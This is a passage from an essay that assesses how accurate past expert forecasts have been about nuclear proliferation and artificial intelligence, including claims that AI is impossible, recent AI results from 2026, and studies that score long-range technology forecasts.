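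CNAS's *Toward a More Proliferated World?* (2020) credits a combination of treaties, American security guarantees and penalties such as sanctions with limiting the spread of nuclear weapons. The guarantees are a good explanation for why West Germany, Italy and Japan didn't build them. The agencies expected German interest in a bomb to rise if Germans began to doubt that the United States would use nuclear weapons to defend them. But guarantees don't explain why Sweden, which had no such alliance, gave up its programme.

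The effect of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 is harder to measure, because governments that did not want a bomb were the most willing to sign. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea left. A treaty can still make a government's decision against the bomb last. In 1963 the agencies predicted that even an incomplete agreement would strengthen domestic opponents of the bomb wherever they existed.

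Lack of demand is probably the most important explanation. American analysts concluded in 1985 that the incentives to build nuclear weapons had "not been as strong as once thought", and that over the previous decade the costs had risen and the expected gains had shrunk. Demand also depends on the other factors, since an ally that trusts its protector has less reason to want a bomb.

The number of nuclear states could still rise. An article on the History News Network quotes two Brookings analysts who argue that if the United States fails to help Ukraine keep its territory, Kennedy's prediction "may wind up just being premature, not wrong". The article itself describes a wave of proliferation as less likely than many people believe. Kennedy's prediction was about the 1970s, so more nuclear states in the 2030s would not make it correct.

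### Did the warnings defeat themselves?

Kennedy's defenders can reply that his warning helped prevent what it described. The Council for a Livable World points out that he was arguing for a test ban. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed one less than five months later. In 1965 a presidential panel, the Committee on Nuclear Proliferation, reported that a major American effort might halt or slow the spread of nuclear weapons. Lavoy says that President Johnson's government made this a priority and that the spread slowed as a result.

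The reply is plausible but not enough on its own, because anyone whose predicted disaster fails to happen can say the same. A historian could test it by checking when each government made its decision. The Pentagon judged motivation to be low or very low in Canada, Italy and Japan a month before Kennedy spoke, so his warning can't have created their reluctance. It could have had more influence in Sweden and West Germany, and in Japan after China's test. Cabinet papers from those countries could show whether ministers changed course because of American pressure, a treaty, or reasons of their own.

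A forecaster can also make the reply testable beforehand by giving one number with the proposed policy and another without it. McNamara's memorandum made this comparison in its title, "The Diffusion of Nuclear Weapons with and without a Test Ban Agreement". But the treaty of August 1963 allowed underground tests, and American analysts judged the following year that their cost was unlikely to deter a country from building a bomb. If the warnings worked, they probably did so mainly through later policies.

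Taiwan and South Korea provide the clearest evidence that such policies could work. Taiwan began a secret weapons programme in the late 1960s, after China's first test, and South Korea began one in the 1970s. Both stopped under heavy American pressure. Neither was in McNamara's table of possible nuclear states.

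## Machine intelligence, declared both impossible and imminent

In 1960 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable "of doing any work that a man can do". In the same year the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel published what he considered an almost complete demonstration that no computer, working alone, would ever translate as well as a qualified person. By 1980 machines could still do very little of the work people did. Bar-Hillel's claim held up for decades longer but has also proved wrong.

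### Dates without a calculation

Writers usually date Simon's sentence to 1965, when he reprinted it in a book. Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, traces it to 1960 and notes that Simon added a qualification. Simon thought people would keep a comparative advantage in some jobs, such as operating earth-moving equipment or serving customers face to face. He therefore expected people to still have work in 1980, even though machines would technically be able to do it. Even with this qualification, the forecast was wrong. He had also said in 1957 that a computer would be the world chess champion within ten years, but no computer beat the champion in a match until 1997.

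The mathematician I. J. Good was more careful. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", which gives a range of 1972 to 1989. He was assuming it would happen within a century, which he thought more likely than not. In 1962 he predicted 1978, at a cost of about $500 million, give or take a factor of ten. By 1970 he expected a machine far cleverer than any person around 1994, plus or minus ten years. Between 1959 and 1970, his central date had moved about 15 years later.

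Neither man derived his date from an estimate of what the machine would need. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, supplied some of the numbers in 1963. He wrote that the brain had about ten billion nerve cells (the modern count is 86 billion), while the networks researchers simulated had a few thousand at best. With 5,000 cells as the starting point,

10¹⁰ ÷ 5,000 = 2 × 10⁶ ≈ 2²¹

so the networks had to double in size 21 times, or about once a year to meet a twenty-year deadline. This calculation would not have saved anyone from optimism. Gordon Moore reported in 1965 that the number of components on a chip was doubling about every year, which would have made Simon's date look reasonable. The pace later slowed to roughly one doubling every two years. Shannon also saw a bigger problem, which was that nobody would know how to connect ten billion cells even if they had them.

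Some people did ask about the missing rate of progress. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky offered to bet at a 1961 panel discussion that a properly programmed IBM 704 could read printed letters faster than a person. John Pierce of Bell Labs replied, "These are nice bets, but how long do we have to wait?"

The most extreme forecast of the period may be fake. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average human in three to eight years. Muehlhauser found that Minsky vehemently denied saying it, and that the article was unreliable in other ways, such as calling Alan Turing "Ronald". But Minsky did make an optimistic forecast in 1967, when he wrote that the problem of artificial intelligence would be substantially solved "within a generation".

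### From "soon" to "inevitable"

Later writers made a stronger claim with less attention to dates. Fisher and Severini trace it to the science-fiction author and computer scientist Vernor Vinge, who asserted in 1983 that technological progress would inevitably escape human control in a "singularity". He thought people could be more certain of this outcome than of the process leading to it, which he called "not important". In 1993 he did describe a process with three parts: technology keeps accelerating, intelligent machines design better ones, and people race to build them because the winner gains so much.

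The inventor Ray Kurzweil tried to give this a stronger basis. Any single technology follows an S-curve, growing exponentially and then levelling off, but he argued that each new technology takes over from the last on a steeper curve, so overall progress stays exponential. He extended this pattern back to the Big Bang and forward to a merger of human and machine intelligence in the mid-2040s. In 2009, the philosopher Nick Bostrom made the more modest claim that the transformation was likely if current trends continued and superintelligence was feasible.

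Fisher and Severini argue that Vinge and Kurzweil took on a heavy burden of proof and based their confidence on a view of history rather than knowledge of machines. Their best example is Henry Adams, an American historian who started from the doubling of coal output in the 1900s and extended the pattern to human thought. He predicted that the rate of progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

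Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, propose testing such laws by asking whether they would still hold if history had gone slightly differently. A few more meteor impacts could have delayed the evolution of intelligence by millions of years, so no law fixes the timing of both evolution and computing. Moore's law does much better on this test, because it is hard to think of a small change that would have stopped computers from improving while industrial civilisation continued.

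Fisher and Severini's criticism therefore works against Kurzweil's cosmic law and Vinge's 1983 claim, which no observation of a machine could have contradicted. It is weaker against forecasts that extend a measured trend in what machines can do, because a year of new data can prove them wrong.

They also point out that the belief that AI is coming puts pressure on companies and governments to build it first. Kennedy's defenders say that his warning about nuclear weapons helped to prevent what it described, whereas a forecast of AI would help to bring it about. If a forecast comes true partly because people acted on it, its success is not evidence that the original reasons for it were good.

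### The box in the pen

In mid-1952, Bar-Hillel was probably the only person in the world working more than half-time on machine translation. By 1958, the field employed over 200 people. In *Machine Translation*, Bar-Hillel (1953) wrote that accurate, fully automatic translation would require storage for "trillions of bits", programs that learn, or both. He thought such translation was out of the question in the near future.

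Seven years later he went much further. Bar-Hillel (1960), in *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages*, declared the goal unattainable "not only in the near future but altogether". He set out the reason in an appendix, *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (1960), using a story about a boy who is looking for his toy box and finds it. The story continues, "The box was in the pen." The argument runs:

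1. "Pen" can mean a writing tool or a small enclosure where children play, and most languages have different words for these, so a translator must choose.
2. Readers choose the playpen at once because they know how big pens, toy boxes and playpens are. The surrounding words do not contain this information.
3. A machine would therefore need a universal encyclopedia as well as a dictionary.
4. Such a machine is "utterly chimerical". People know infinitely many facts. Someone who knows that a room has eight chairs also knows that it has more than five and fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on. People infer such facts when they need them, and nobody had a serious proposal for a machine that could.
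5. So no program could match a qualified translator without a human editor.

The first three steps are sound, give or take the word "encyclopedia". The failure was in step 4, where Bar-Hillel assumed that people would have to write down the knowledge and the rules for using it. *Learning Probabilistic Models of Word Sense Disambiguation* (2007) grants that supplying so much knowledge by hand is impractical, and describes methods that learn from large amounts of ordinary text as a viable alternative. Language models have since taken this approach much further. A model learns to predict the next word in a huge body of text, and predicting well requires it to pick up a good deal about boxes, pens and children. Current chatbots have no trouble with the toy box. (They have probably also read about it, since the example is famous.)

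Bar-Hillel came close to seeing this. In his main 1960 paper, he wrote that only machines able to learn, "in a sophisticated sense of this word", could ever translate consistently well. But he thought that colleagues overrated statistics about language, and *The Future of Machine Translation* (Bar-Hillel, 1962) called speculation about learning machines premature at best. He also repeated that machine translation would "never" approach the quality of qualified translators' work. His 1953 estimate was better than either later argument. A language model with 70 billion parameters, at 16 bits each, learns 1.1 trillion bits.

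Bar-Hillel's standard was the quality of an average qualified translator, not perfection. *REBEAL* (2026) ranks human reference translations against machine systems from the annual WMT competitions, and its title says the human ones "Are No Longer the Best Translation". The references vary in quality, and the competitions don't cover every language or kind of text, but the comparison is close to the one he asked for.

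Bar-Hillel's practical advice was good for decades. In 1962 he calculated that if a hundred scientists each needed twelve minutes to read a machine translation of a page and six to read a human one, using the machine would add ten hours of reading to save two hours of translating. In 1966 a committee chaired by Pierce reported that no machine had translated general scientific text and that none soon would, and the US government cut off its funding for the field. Bar-Hillel would have a strong claim to be one of the best forecasters in the history of computing if he had limited his predictions to the machines then in prospect.

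### Dreyfus on methods and on computers

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher with no background in computing, published *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* in 1965 for the RAND Corporation, a research institute. AI researchers at the time mostly wrote explicit rules for manipulating symbols. Dreyfus argued that people do not think this way, because they rely on context to understand ambiguous sentences and recognise objects by unconscious processes that they cannot state as rules. He also noticed that early successes in the field repeatedly led to grand claims, then to unexpected difficulties and disappointment. He correctly predicted that the optimism of 1965 would also end in disappointment.

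Armstrong and colleagues compare Dreyfus with the organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which gave artificial intelligence its name. The organisers, who included Shannon, Minsky and the designer of an IBM computer, proposed that ten people could make a significant advance in one summer on problems such as getting machines to use language and form concepts. Dreyfus's analysis proved much sounder, often for the reasons he gave, though Armstrong and colleagues think a reasonable observer would have trusted the organisers, who had better credentials and a well-organised plan.

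But he also suggested that computers in general might be near the limit of what they could do, and concluded that in the long run researchers would have to think of "non-digital automata". Today's AI systems run on digital computers. Muehlhauser defends him, arguing that "digital computer" in the report often meant a computer programmed with the methods of the day. That reading is fair for much of the report, but it is hard to apply to a recommendation to build something non-digital.

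Dreyfus had good evidence that hand-written rules would fail, but his conclusion that digital machines were limited also assumed that they could only follow rules of the kind programmers were then writing. A digital computer can also simulate a network of simple units that adjusts its own connections, without anyone having to state what it has learned.

Shannon avoided this mistake in 1961. He agreed that the computers of the time handled patterns, judgement and translation badly, and suspected that such work needed a different type of machine, one that dealt naturally in "patterns, concepts, and vague similarities". But he said only that such machines might well exist, and that an ordinary computer with enough memory could in principle imitate a brain if anyone could describe the brain.

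### A system that no model can capture

In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) argue that artificial general intelligence is mathematically impossible. They are materialists who hold that human intelligence comes from a complex system, a body and brain in a changing natural and social world, and that such systems are non-ergodic.

In an ergodic process, following one case for a long time gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. Landgrebe and Smith illustrate a non-ergodic process with a gamble that multiplies a player's money by 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. The average across all players grows by 5% a round, but a typical player loses about 5%, because √(1.5 × 0.6) ≈ 0.949. If everyone starts with £100, after a hundred rounds a few enormous winners raise the average to about £13,000, while the typical player has 52 pence.

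They apply this to machine learning as follows:

1. A learning program minimises its average error on past examples.
2. That average is a reliable guide to future errors only if the future examples come from the same distribution.
3. Human life is non-ergodic, so the distribution keeps changing and no sample of it is adequate.
4. So nobody can obtain an adequate model of human intelligence. Computers can only run models, so no computer will have it.

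Steps 1 and 2 are standard statistics. Step 3 shows at most that a program is not guaranteed to perform well in new conditions, and neither are people. Step 4 follows only if a machine must contain an adequate model of the whole human system to match what people do. Chess programs beat their programmers without any model of them. Landgrebe and Smith themselves say that the brain responds well to non-ergodic events "without any preparation", although no mathematics can capture those events. If so, a physical system can act intelligently without a complete model of its surroundings, and they need a separate reason why a computer could not.

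Supporters of AI often reply that a computer could simulate a brain atom by atom. Landgrebe and Smith answer that this would require measuring the starting state of about 10²⁶ particles, which nobody can do. They are right, but engineers do not need to copy a brain to build an intelligent machine, just as the Wrights did not need to copy a bird to build an airplane.

They propose testing their view by giving machines material that was absent from training, is continually renewed, and is hard to optimise for. They predict that machines will fail because machines cannot cope with unfamiliar sequences of text. Sustained success would count against their view.

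### A proof that learning is intractable

Iris van Rooij, Olivia Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, offer an actual theorem. They imagine an engineer who can sample as much human behaviour as she likes and wants a program that behaves like a person. For each situation *s*, let *B*ₛ be the set of things a person might do, out of all possible behaviours *B*. The program *A* has to beat chance by some small margin ε:

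probability that *A*(*s*) is in *B*ₛ ≥ |*B*ₛ| ÷ |*B*| + ε

If a person might do 3 of 100 possible things, picking at random succeeds 3% of the time, so the program needs to succeed only slightly more often than that. Van Rooij and colleagues prove that a method guaranteed to find such a program efficiently, whenever one of limited length exists, could also solve problems that nearly all computer scientists believe have no efficient solution. They conclude that creating human-like AI this way is intractable, and that any system companies build in the short run is at best a "decoy".

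As with the halting problem, the theorem rules out only a method that works in every case, including distributions of behaviour designed to be as hard to learn as a good cipher is to break. Applying it to people assumes that human behaviour is among the hard cases, which Michael Guerzhoy called unjustified in a 2024 reply. He added that a repaired proof would have to define "human-like" precisely and account for the built-in biases of particular learning systems, which make some patterns much easier to learn than others.

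Language models are already evidence against the premise in the case of writing, since they produce replies that a person might give vastly more often than random strings of words would. Van Rooij and colleagues can answer that their theorem concerns how the required resources grow as situations become longer and more complicated, and that success on short ones doesn't rule out those requirements growing explosively later. Researchers could check this by measuring how much more data and computing a system needs as tasks get longer. If those needs kept rising only moderately, the theorem would still be true but would not apply to people.

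### Results from late 2026

In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured a tight limit on how far the number of primes below any given number can differ from a smooth estimate. In 2014 Armstrong and colleagues used this conjecture, the Riemann hypothesis, as their example of a problem that needs insight as well as hard work, and asked how anyone could predict when it would be solved. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's AI model Claude had proved it.

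The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several checking programs. No human-readable version exists. *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026) says that Alpöge's attempt at one passed 250,000 pages, and that he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop".

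This refutes, at least for mathematics, Landgrebe and Smith's prediction that machines cannot cope with text absent from their training. Their complaint about leaked benchmarks does not apply here, because Claude could not have memorised a proof that did not exist. The complaint is fair in other cases. They cite an audit in which OpenAI found material flaws in 59.4% of 138 programming problems from a popular test, and signs that models had seen some of the answers.

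The proof does not refute Landgrebe and Smith's main claim. Mathematics has fixed rules, and they could say it is the kind of orderly system they always expected computers to handle. Alpöge also did part of the thinking. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. A harder test of their claim would be whether a machine could run a business or negotiate for a client over several years, through events nobody foresaw when it was trained.

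The evaluation group METR tests models on tasks closer to ordinary work. Its November 2026 report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, estimates models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured in hours of skilled human work. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks, and METR finds that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months.

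This is hard to reconcile with the view that programs can manage only short, familiar tasks. It does not affect the theorem of van Rooij and colleagues, because METR's tasks do not sample all human behaviour. Most of them involve software, and the 27-hour figure comes from tasks whose answers a computer or a person can check.

METR's trend also gives believers in rapid progress a growth rate, which Simon and Good lacked. To reach a working year, about 2,000 hours, the horizon would have to grow from 27 hours by a factor of about 74, or 6.2 doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, that would take about 22 months, until the autumn of 2028. If the doubling time returned to seven months, METR's estimate in early 2025, it would take until the middle of 2030. Either forecast is much better founded than Simon's, and anyone can check it every few months.

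Forecasting machines that can do any human job from METR's trend requires two further assumptions. The first is that the trend will continue, but the triple product in fusion research also doubled steadily until the late 1990s and then stopped. The second is that success half the time on software tasks will carry over to reliable work of other kinds, including operating the earth-moving equipment Simon mentioned. The growth so far makes a confident "never" look very weak, but METR's measurements don't establish that such machines are "inevitable by 2028."

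### By man or machine

The theorem by van Rooij and colleagues assumes something slightly stronger than P ≠ NP, the conjecture that some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check. Nearly all experts believe the conjecture, but as of early December 2026 nobody has proved it, and two leading complexity theorists disagree about how long a proof will take.

In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (December 2026), Lance Fortnow sees no good approach to a proof and stands by an old prediction: "I won't see a proof in my lifetime by man or machine". On 25 November, after a run of AI results in the field, Scott Aaronson wrote that he now feels "in my bones, for the first time ever" that a proof is not far off.

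Fortnow's view rests on more than his failure to see a way to settle the question. Since 1975, theorists have shown that several broad families of methods cannot settle it, and Aaronson helped prove one of these results in 2008. But the results apply only to proofs that use those methods, and a new idea could get around them, as supersymmetry got around the Coleman-Mandula theorem. Aaronson's evidence is that AI systems have recently been solving problems that people had failed to solve for decades. This is real evidence, but it bears only weakly on this problem, and he reports a feeling rather than an estimate.

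Given the past three months in mathematics, Fortnow's "or machine" looks too confident. A proof tomorrow would show that he was wrong. Aaronson has not said how soon he means by "not far", so his prediction has no date after which it would be wrong.

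## What large samples of forecasts show

The cases so far show that experts can be confidently wrong about a technology in either direction, but not how often. To learn that, researchers have to collect many old forecasts and count how many came true. Several groups have done this for long-range technology forecasts, and the share they counted as right ranges from 14% to 89%. Much of that difference comes from how they counted.

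### A hundred innovations for the year 2000

In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published a list of 100 technical innovations that they thought very likely by the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had eight experts grade the list on a five-point scale. A forecast counted as right if its average grade was at least "Okay", the second highest (Muehlhauser, 2016, *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*), and about 45 of the 100 met that standard.

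Forecasts about computers and communication were about 80% right, while forecasts in all other fields were less than about 50% right. Albright suggests this is because computers were already getting steadily better and cheaper in 1967, so forecasters had a trend to extend. The forecasts the panel graded highest included cheap worldwide communication and the pervasive use of computers in business. It gave its lowest grades to human hibernation, mining with nuclear explosives, and inexpensive ground-based missile defence.

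Whether 45% is a good score depends on how sure Kahn and Wiener were. A forecaster is well calibrated if events given a 90% chance happen about 90% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Kahn and Wiener gave no probabilities for the 100 innovations, but Muehlhauser noticed that their second list, of 25 "less likely" innovations, suggests how sure they were. They called the items on that list even-money bets, "give or take a factor of five". Odds between 1 to 5 and 5 to 1 correspond to probabilities between 17% and 83%, so they must have put the items on the first list above 83%. If that reading is right, they were very overconfident.

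### How one forecast can be both right and wrong

Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, used a stricter rule, counting a forecast as right only if the event happened within 30% of the forecast's time horizon on either side of the predicted date. For example, a forecast made in 1990 for 2000 was right only if the event came between 1997 and 2003. By this rule, 38% to 39% of forecasts for up to ten years ahead were right, but only 14% of longer ones.

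Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, reported a far higher figure, an average score of 0.76. They took 81 forecasts for around 2020 from five works of the 1990s, one of them a novel, and asked ten senior US Army scientists to grade them. A forecast counted as right if the technology existed anywhere in the world by 2020 as a tested system, a product for sale or equipment in use. The scientists could also give partial credit.

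The same forecast can be right under one rule and wrong under the other. Suppose someone predicted in 1995 that armies would have robotic scout vehicles in 2020, and the first one entered service in 2005. Kott and Perconti would count this forecast as right. Fye and colleagues would count it as wrong, because they would allow 7.5 years either side of 2020 and the vehicle arrived 15 years early. Their figure of 14% correct therefore doesn't mean that the other 86% of the predicted technologies never arrived.

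Kott and Perconti also found that, by looser standards, 81% of forecasts were at least half right and 89% pointed to a direction of research that was still active and making progress. The 89% figure is a poor measure of accuracy, since Bhabha's 1955 forecast of fusion power within two decades would count as a success. Their comparison between fields is more useful. Forecasts about sensing, networks and other information technology averaged 0.87, against 0.65 for weapons, vehicles and protection, the same pattern Albright found.

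The foundation Open Philanthropy, where Muehlhauser worked, commissioned a further study of forecasts for ten or more years ahead. Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, extracted 769 forecasts from 16 documents and could verify 435. Only 128 of these were about technology, and the rest covered subjects such as population and the economy.

| Study | Forecasts scored | What counted as right | Share right |
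|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 100, for the year 2000 | average grade of "Okay" or better | about 45% |
| Fye and colleagues | about 300 | event within 30% of the horizon either side of the date | 38–39% up to ten years, 14% beyond |
| Mullins | 435, for ten or more years ahead | same rule, or the forecaster's own range of dates | 35% (technology: 37%) |
| Kott and Perconti | 81, for about 2020 | technology available by 2020, with partial credit | 76% |

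Mullins found that accuracy did not fall as forecasts looked further ahead. He_rated 34% of ten-year forecasts as right, and 36% of forecasts for more than 20 years. The scoring rule favors longer forecasts, because a 30-year forecast can miss by nine years and still count as right, while a ten-year forecast can miss by only three. But Fye and colleagues used the same rule and found that accuracy fell steeply, so the choice of documents probably matters too.

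### Do numbers help?

Fye and colleagues found that quantitative methods gave the most accurate forecasts. Experts were best at predicting whether an event would happen, and quantitative methods at predicting when. In an extension of the study to 1,055 forecasts, numerical trends again outperformed opinion, according to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026).

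Mullins's figures point the same way at first sight. Forecasts that extended numerical trends were right 48% of the time and those from computer models 38%, against 16% for expert opinion. But nearly all the expert forecasts came from a single RAND report of 1964. Half of the successful trend forecasts, 19 out of 38, came from one NASA document. Without that document,

(38 − 19) ÷ (80 − 28) = 19 ÷ 52 ≈ 37%

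which is no better than the models. The larger samples are better evidence that numbers help, though they mostly concern extending a trend. LeConte and Bickerton did something different when they calculated what a machine would need, and none of these studies tests how often such calculations lead to the right answer.

Old forecasts are often too vague to score. The RAND report predicted that by 1984 armies would use a lightweight, rocket-type personal weapon, although the bazooka dates from 1942. It also expected "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, concluded that scoring old forecasts teaches little, because forecasters seldom said how confident they were and nobody recorded what a simple rule or an ordinary person would have predicted at the time. These studies therefore can't measure skill, but they are good evidence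 that a date confidently forecast two or three decades ahead deserves little trust.

### Strict and lenient graders

In an article, the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis put the accuracy of Ray Kurzweil's predictions at 86%. The figure includes 115 of 147 predictions counted as correct and another 12 counted as "essentially correct" because they were only a year or two off. Dan Luu, a software engineer, checked the Wikipedia list of predictions that the article cited and found that 7% were accurate.

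Graders can differ this much because most predictions contain several claims. Suppose a futurist says that by 2009 people will dictate most of their text to computers. A lenient grader marks the prediction correct because dictation software was on sale in 2009, while a strict grader marks it wrong because most people were still typing. The strict grader is right here, because "most" was the surprising part of the prediction.

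The choice of forecasters also affects the results. Luu started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and found poor records throughout, such as 3% accuracy for the physicist Michio Kaku and 10% for Patrick Dixon. Holden Karnofsky reached a more favorable view in his 2022 essay *The track record of futurists seems … fine*, but he was judging the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein.

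The economist Bryan Caplan, who mostly bets against other people's bold predictions, got the only perfect score in Luu's comparison. Anyone can get a high score by predicting that nothing unusual will happen, so a percentage means little without some measure of how hard the predictions were.

### How often the "impossible" happened

The psychologist Philip Tetlock avoided many of these problems by asking the questions himself. For a book published in 2005, he collected 82,361 predictions from 284 experts, who assigned probabilities to fixed sets of answers. *The Peculiar Blindness of Experts* (2019), by David Epstein, reports that events the experts called impossible or nearly so happened 15% of the time, and that events they called a sure thing failed to happen more than a quarter of the time. A review of Tetlock's later book *Superforecasting* puts the second figure at about 27%.

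The forecasts concerned political and economic events, such as elections and changes in growth rates. The experts were clearly overconfident, but their judgments that something was impossible were still informative. Many questions had three possible answers, so an answer picked at random would come true a third of the time, more than twice as often as the events the experts had ruled out. The figures shouldn't be applied to technology, because someone who dismisses a perpetual motion machine can rely on the conservation of energy, and no comparable law stops a government from falling.

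Popular accounts often say that Tetlock's experts did no better than a dart-throwing chimp. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, reply that the study did not show this. They also scored some forecasts from 1988 and 1997 about which countries would openly become nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. They used the Brier score, which for a single forecast is

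(probability given − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who gives an event a 90% chance scores 0.01 if it happens and 0.81 if it does not, so lower is better. The average over many forecasts splits into three parts:

Brier score = calibration error + uncertainty − resolution

Uncertainty depends only on how common the events are. Resolution measures how well a forecaster separates events that will happen from events that won't. A forecaster who gives every country the average risk can be perfectly calibrated but has no resolution.

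| Forecasters | Calibration error | Uncertainty | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proliferation experts | 0.002 | 0.078 | 0.046 | 0.034 |
| Others | 0.003 | 0.076 | 0.023 | 0.057 |

(The second row is off by 0.001 because of rounding.) Both groups were well calibrated, but the experts did better because they more accurately identified the countries that would go ahead. Both groups overestimated the spread of nuclear weapons, though the experts did so by less. Specialists had no advantage in forecasting changes to national borders.

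The samples were small, with 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997. The scale also went up in steps of 10%, and forecasters had to record anything below 5% as zero, which the instructions described as "virtually impossible". As a result, 65% of the judgements were zero. Many of those forecasters may have meant 3% or 4%, so we can't use their zeros to judge how reliable real impossibility claims are.

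### Forecasts about AI

In 2016 Katja Grace asked 352 AI researchers when machines would reach 32 milestones. Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* scored the answers in 2023. The researchers' median dates were too early for six milestones and too late for another six, and only one result fell outside their 90% range. They correctly predicted that a machine would be able to write a good high-school history essay in 2023.

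Grace repeated the survey in the summer of 2022, and the forecasts were much less accurate. Nine milestones came earlier than the new median dates and none came later. Some had already been reached before the survey, such as beating top poker players, which a program did in 2019 but the 2022 panel expected in 2027. ChatGPT appeared about three months after the survey and met five milestones that the panel had expected to take four to ten years.

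Alexander suspects that researchers tend to give a similar number of years whenever they are asked. Between the two surveys, six years apart, the typical milestone's date moved back by three years. Someone who habitually answered "about six years" would have looked accurate in the 2016 survey but far off in the 2022 one. The question's wording also had a large effect. In 2016 the median date for machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people was 2061, but when Grace asked about automating every occupation, it was 2138.

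A later result makes both panels look too cautious about mathematics. The 2016 panel's median date for machines proving new theorems worthy of top journals was 2066, and the 2022 panel's was 2037. Williams reports that independent mathematicians confirmed the proof of the Riemann hypothesis by Claude and Alpöge in November 2026, 40 years before the first date and 11 years before the second. Alpöge guided the search, so a strict judge might wait for a proof without human help, but 2066 already looks far too late.

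Metaculus, a website where thousands of people compete at forecasting, gives more weight to those who have been right before. Vasco Grilo compared its forecasts on 1,373 yes-or-no questions with a simple formula, Laplace's rule of succession. If something has happened *s* times in *n* chances, the rule puts the probability of it happening next time at

(*s* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2)

Metaculus beat the rule by 1.25 points on questions of all kinds and by 0.88 points, about 30% less, on the 56 questions about AI. The AI questions may simply have been harder. Metaculus's forecasts for general AI have also been unstable. The expected date on one popular question fell from 2055 to 2033 after the language model GPT-3 appeared, rose again, and then dropped sharply in the spring of 2022.

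The annual State of AI Report makes predictions for the next twelve months and later grades them. State of AI Report's *Predictions* lists 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses for the editions of 2018 to 2025, or 57% with half credit for partial hits. The 2025 edition did worse than most, with two hits, five partial hits and three misses. Many of the predictions were for unlikely events, so 57% may be a good result, but the forecasters chose the questions and graded their own answers, so the grading could have been lenient.

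### A fair sample of impossibility claims

Most of these studies collected predictions that something would happen and checked whether it happened on time. None sampled claims that a technology is impossible. *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) comes closest to testing negative claims. Wise compared American predictions from those years with what happened. Fewer than half had come true or were on the way to doing so, and experts did little or no better than other people. Predictions that things would stay the same were about as accurate as predictions of change. But "gas lamps will still light the streets in 20 years" is a much weaker claim than "electric street lamps are impossible".

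Kott and Perconti's list includes a few negative forecasts. The defence analyst Michael O'Hanlon, for example, predicted that laser weapons would not be available on ground or air platforms in 2020. Two other authors on the list expected aircraft with lasers that could destroy other aircraft. O'Hanlon did not say that such weapons were impossible.

Without a fair sample, people fall back on the claims they remember, and the effect on the apparent error rate can be very large. Suppose that experts have called 1,000 proposed machines impossible and were wrong about 100 of them, so the true error rate is 10%. Suppose also that historians still mention 60% of the mistakes but only 2% of the correct dismissals. The remembered record then contains

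100 × 0.60 = 60 mistakes and 900 × 0.02 = 18 correct dismissals

and the apparent error rate is 60 ÷ 78, or 77%. In this example a mistake is 30 times as likely to be remembered as a correct dismissal. Nobody knows the real ratio. If it were 5, the same remembered record would imply a true error rate of 40%, and if it were 100, the true rate would be about 3%. A collection of famous blunders is therefore compatible with experts who are nearly always right and with experts who are wrong almost half the time.

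Historians could draw a better sample like this:

1. Choose a publication that discussed new inventions for many decades, such as *Scientific American*, and stop at 1970 or so to leave time for the outcomes.
2. Search every issue for a fixed list of phrases, such as "impossible", "can never" and "chimerical", and pick claims at random from the results.
3. Have one team record each claim in full, with its qualifiers, the kind of impossibility it asserts and the argument behind it.
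4. Have a second team find out whether anyone has since built the thing, without seeing who made the claim or why.
5. Publish every claim in the sample, including those too vague to judge.

The first team would know that aeroplanes exist, and might judge the arguments against them more harshly for that reason. Replacing the name of each machine with a blank would help a little. The sample would not have to be enormous. If the true error rate is near 10%, estimating it to within 4 percentage points with 95% confidence takes

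(1.96 ÷ 0.04)² × 0.1 × 0.9 ≈ 216 claims

as long as the claims are independent.

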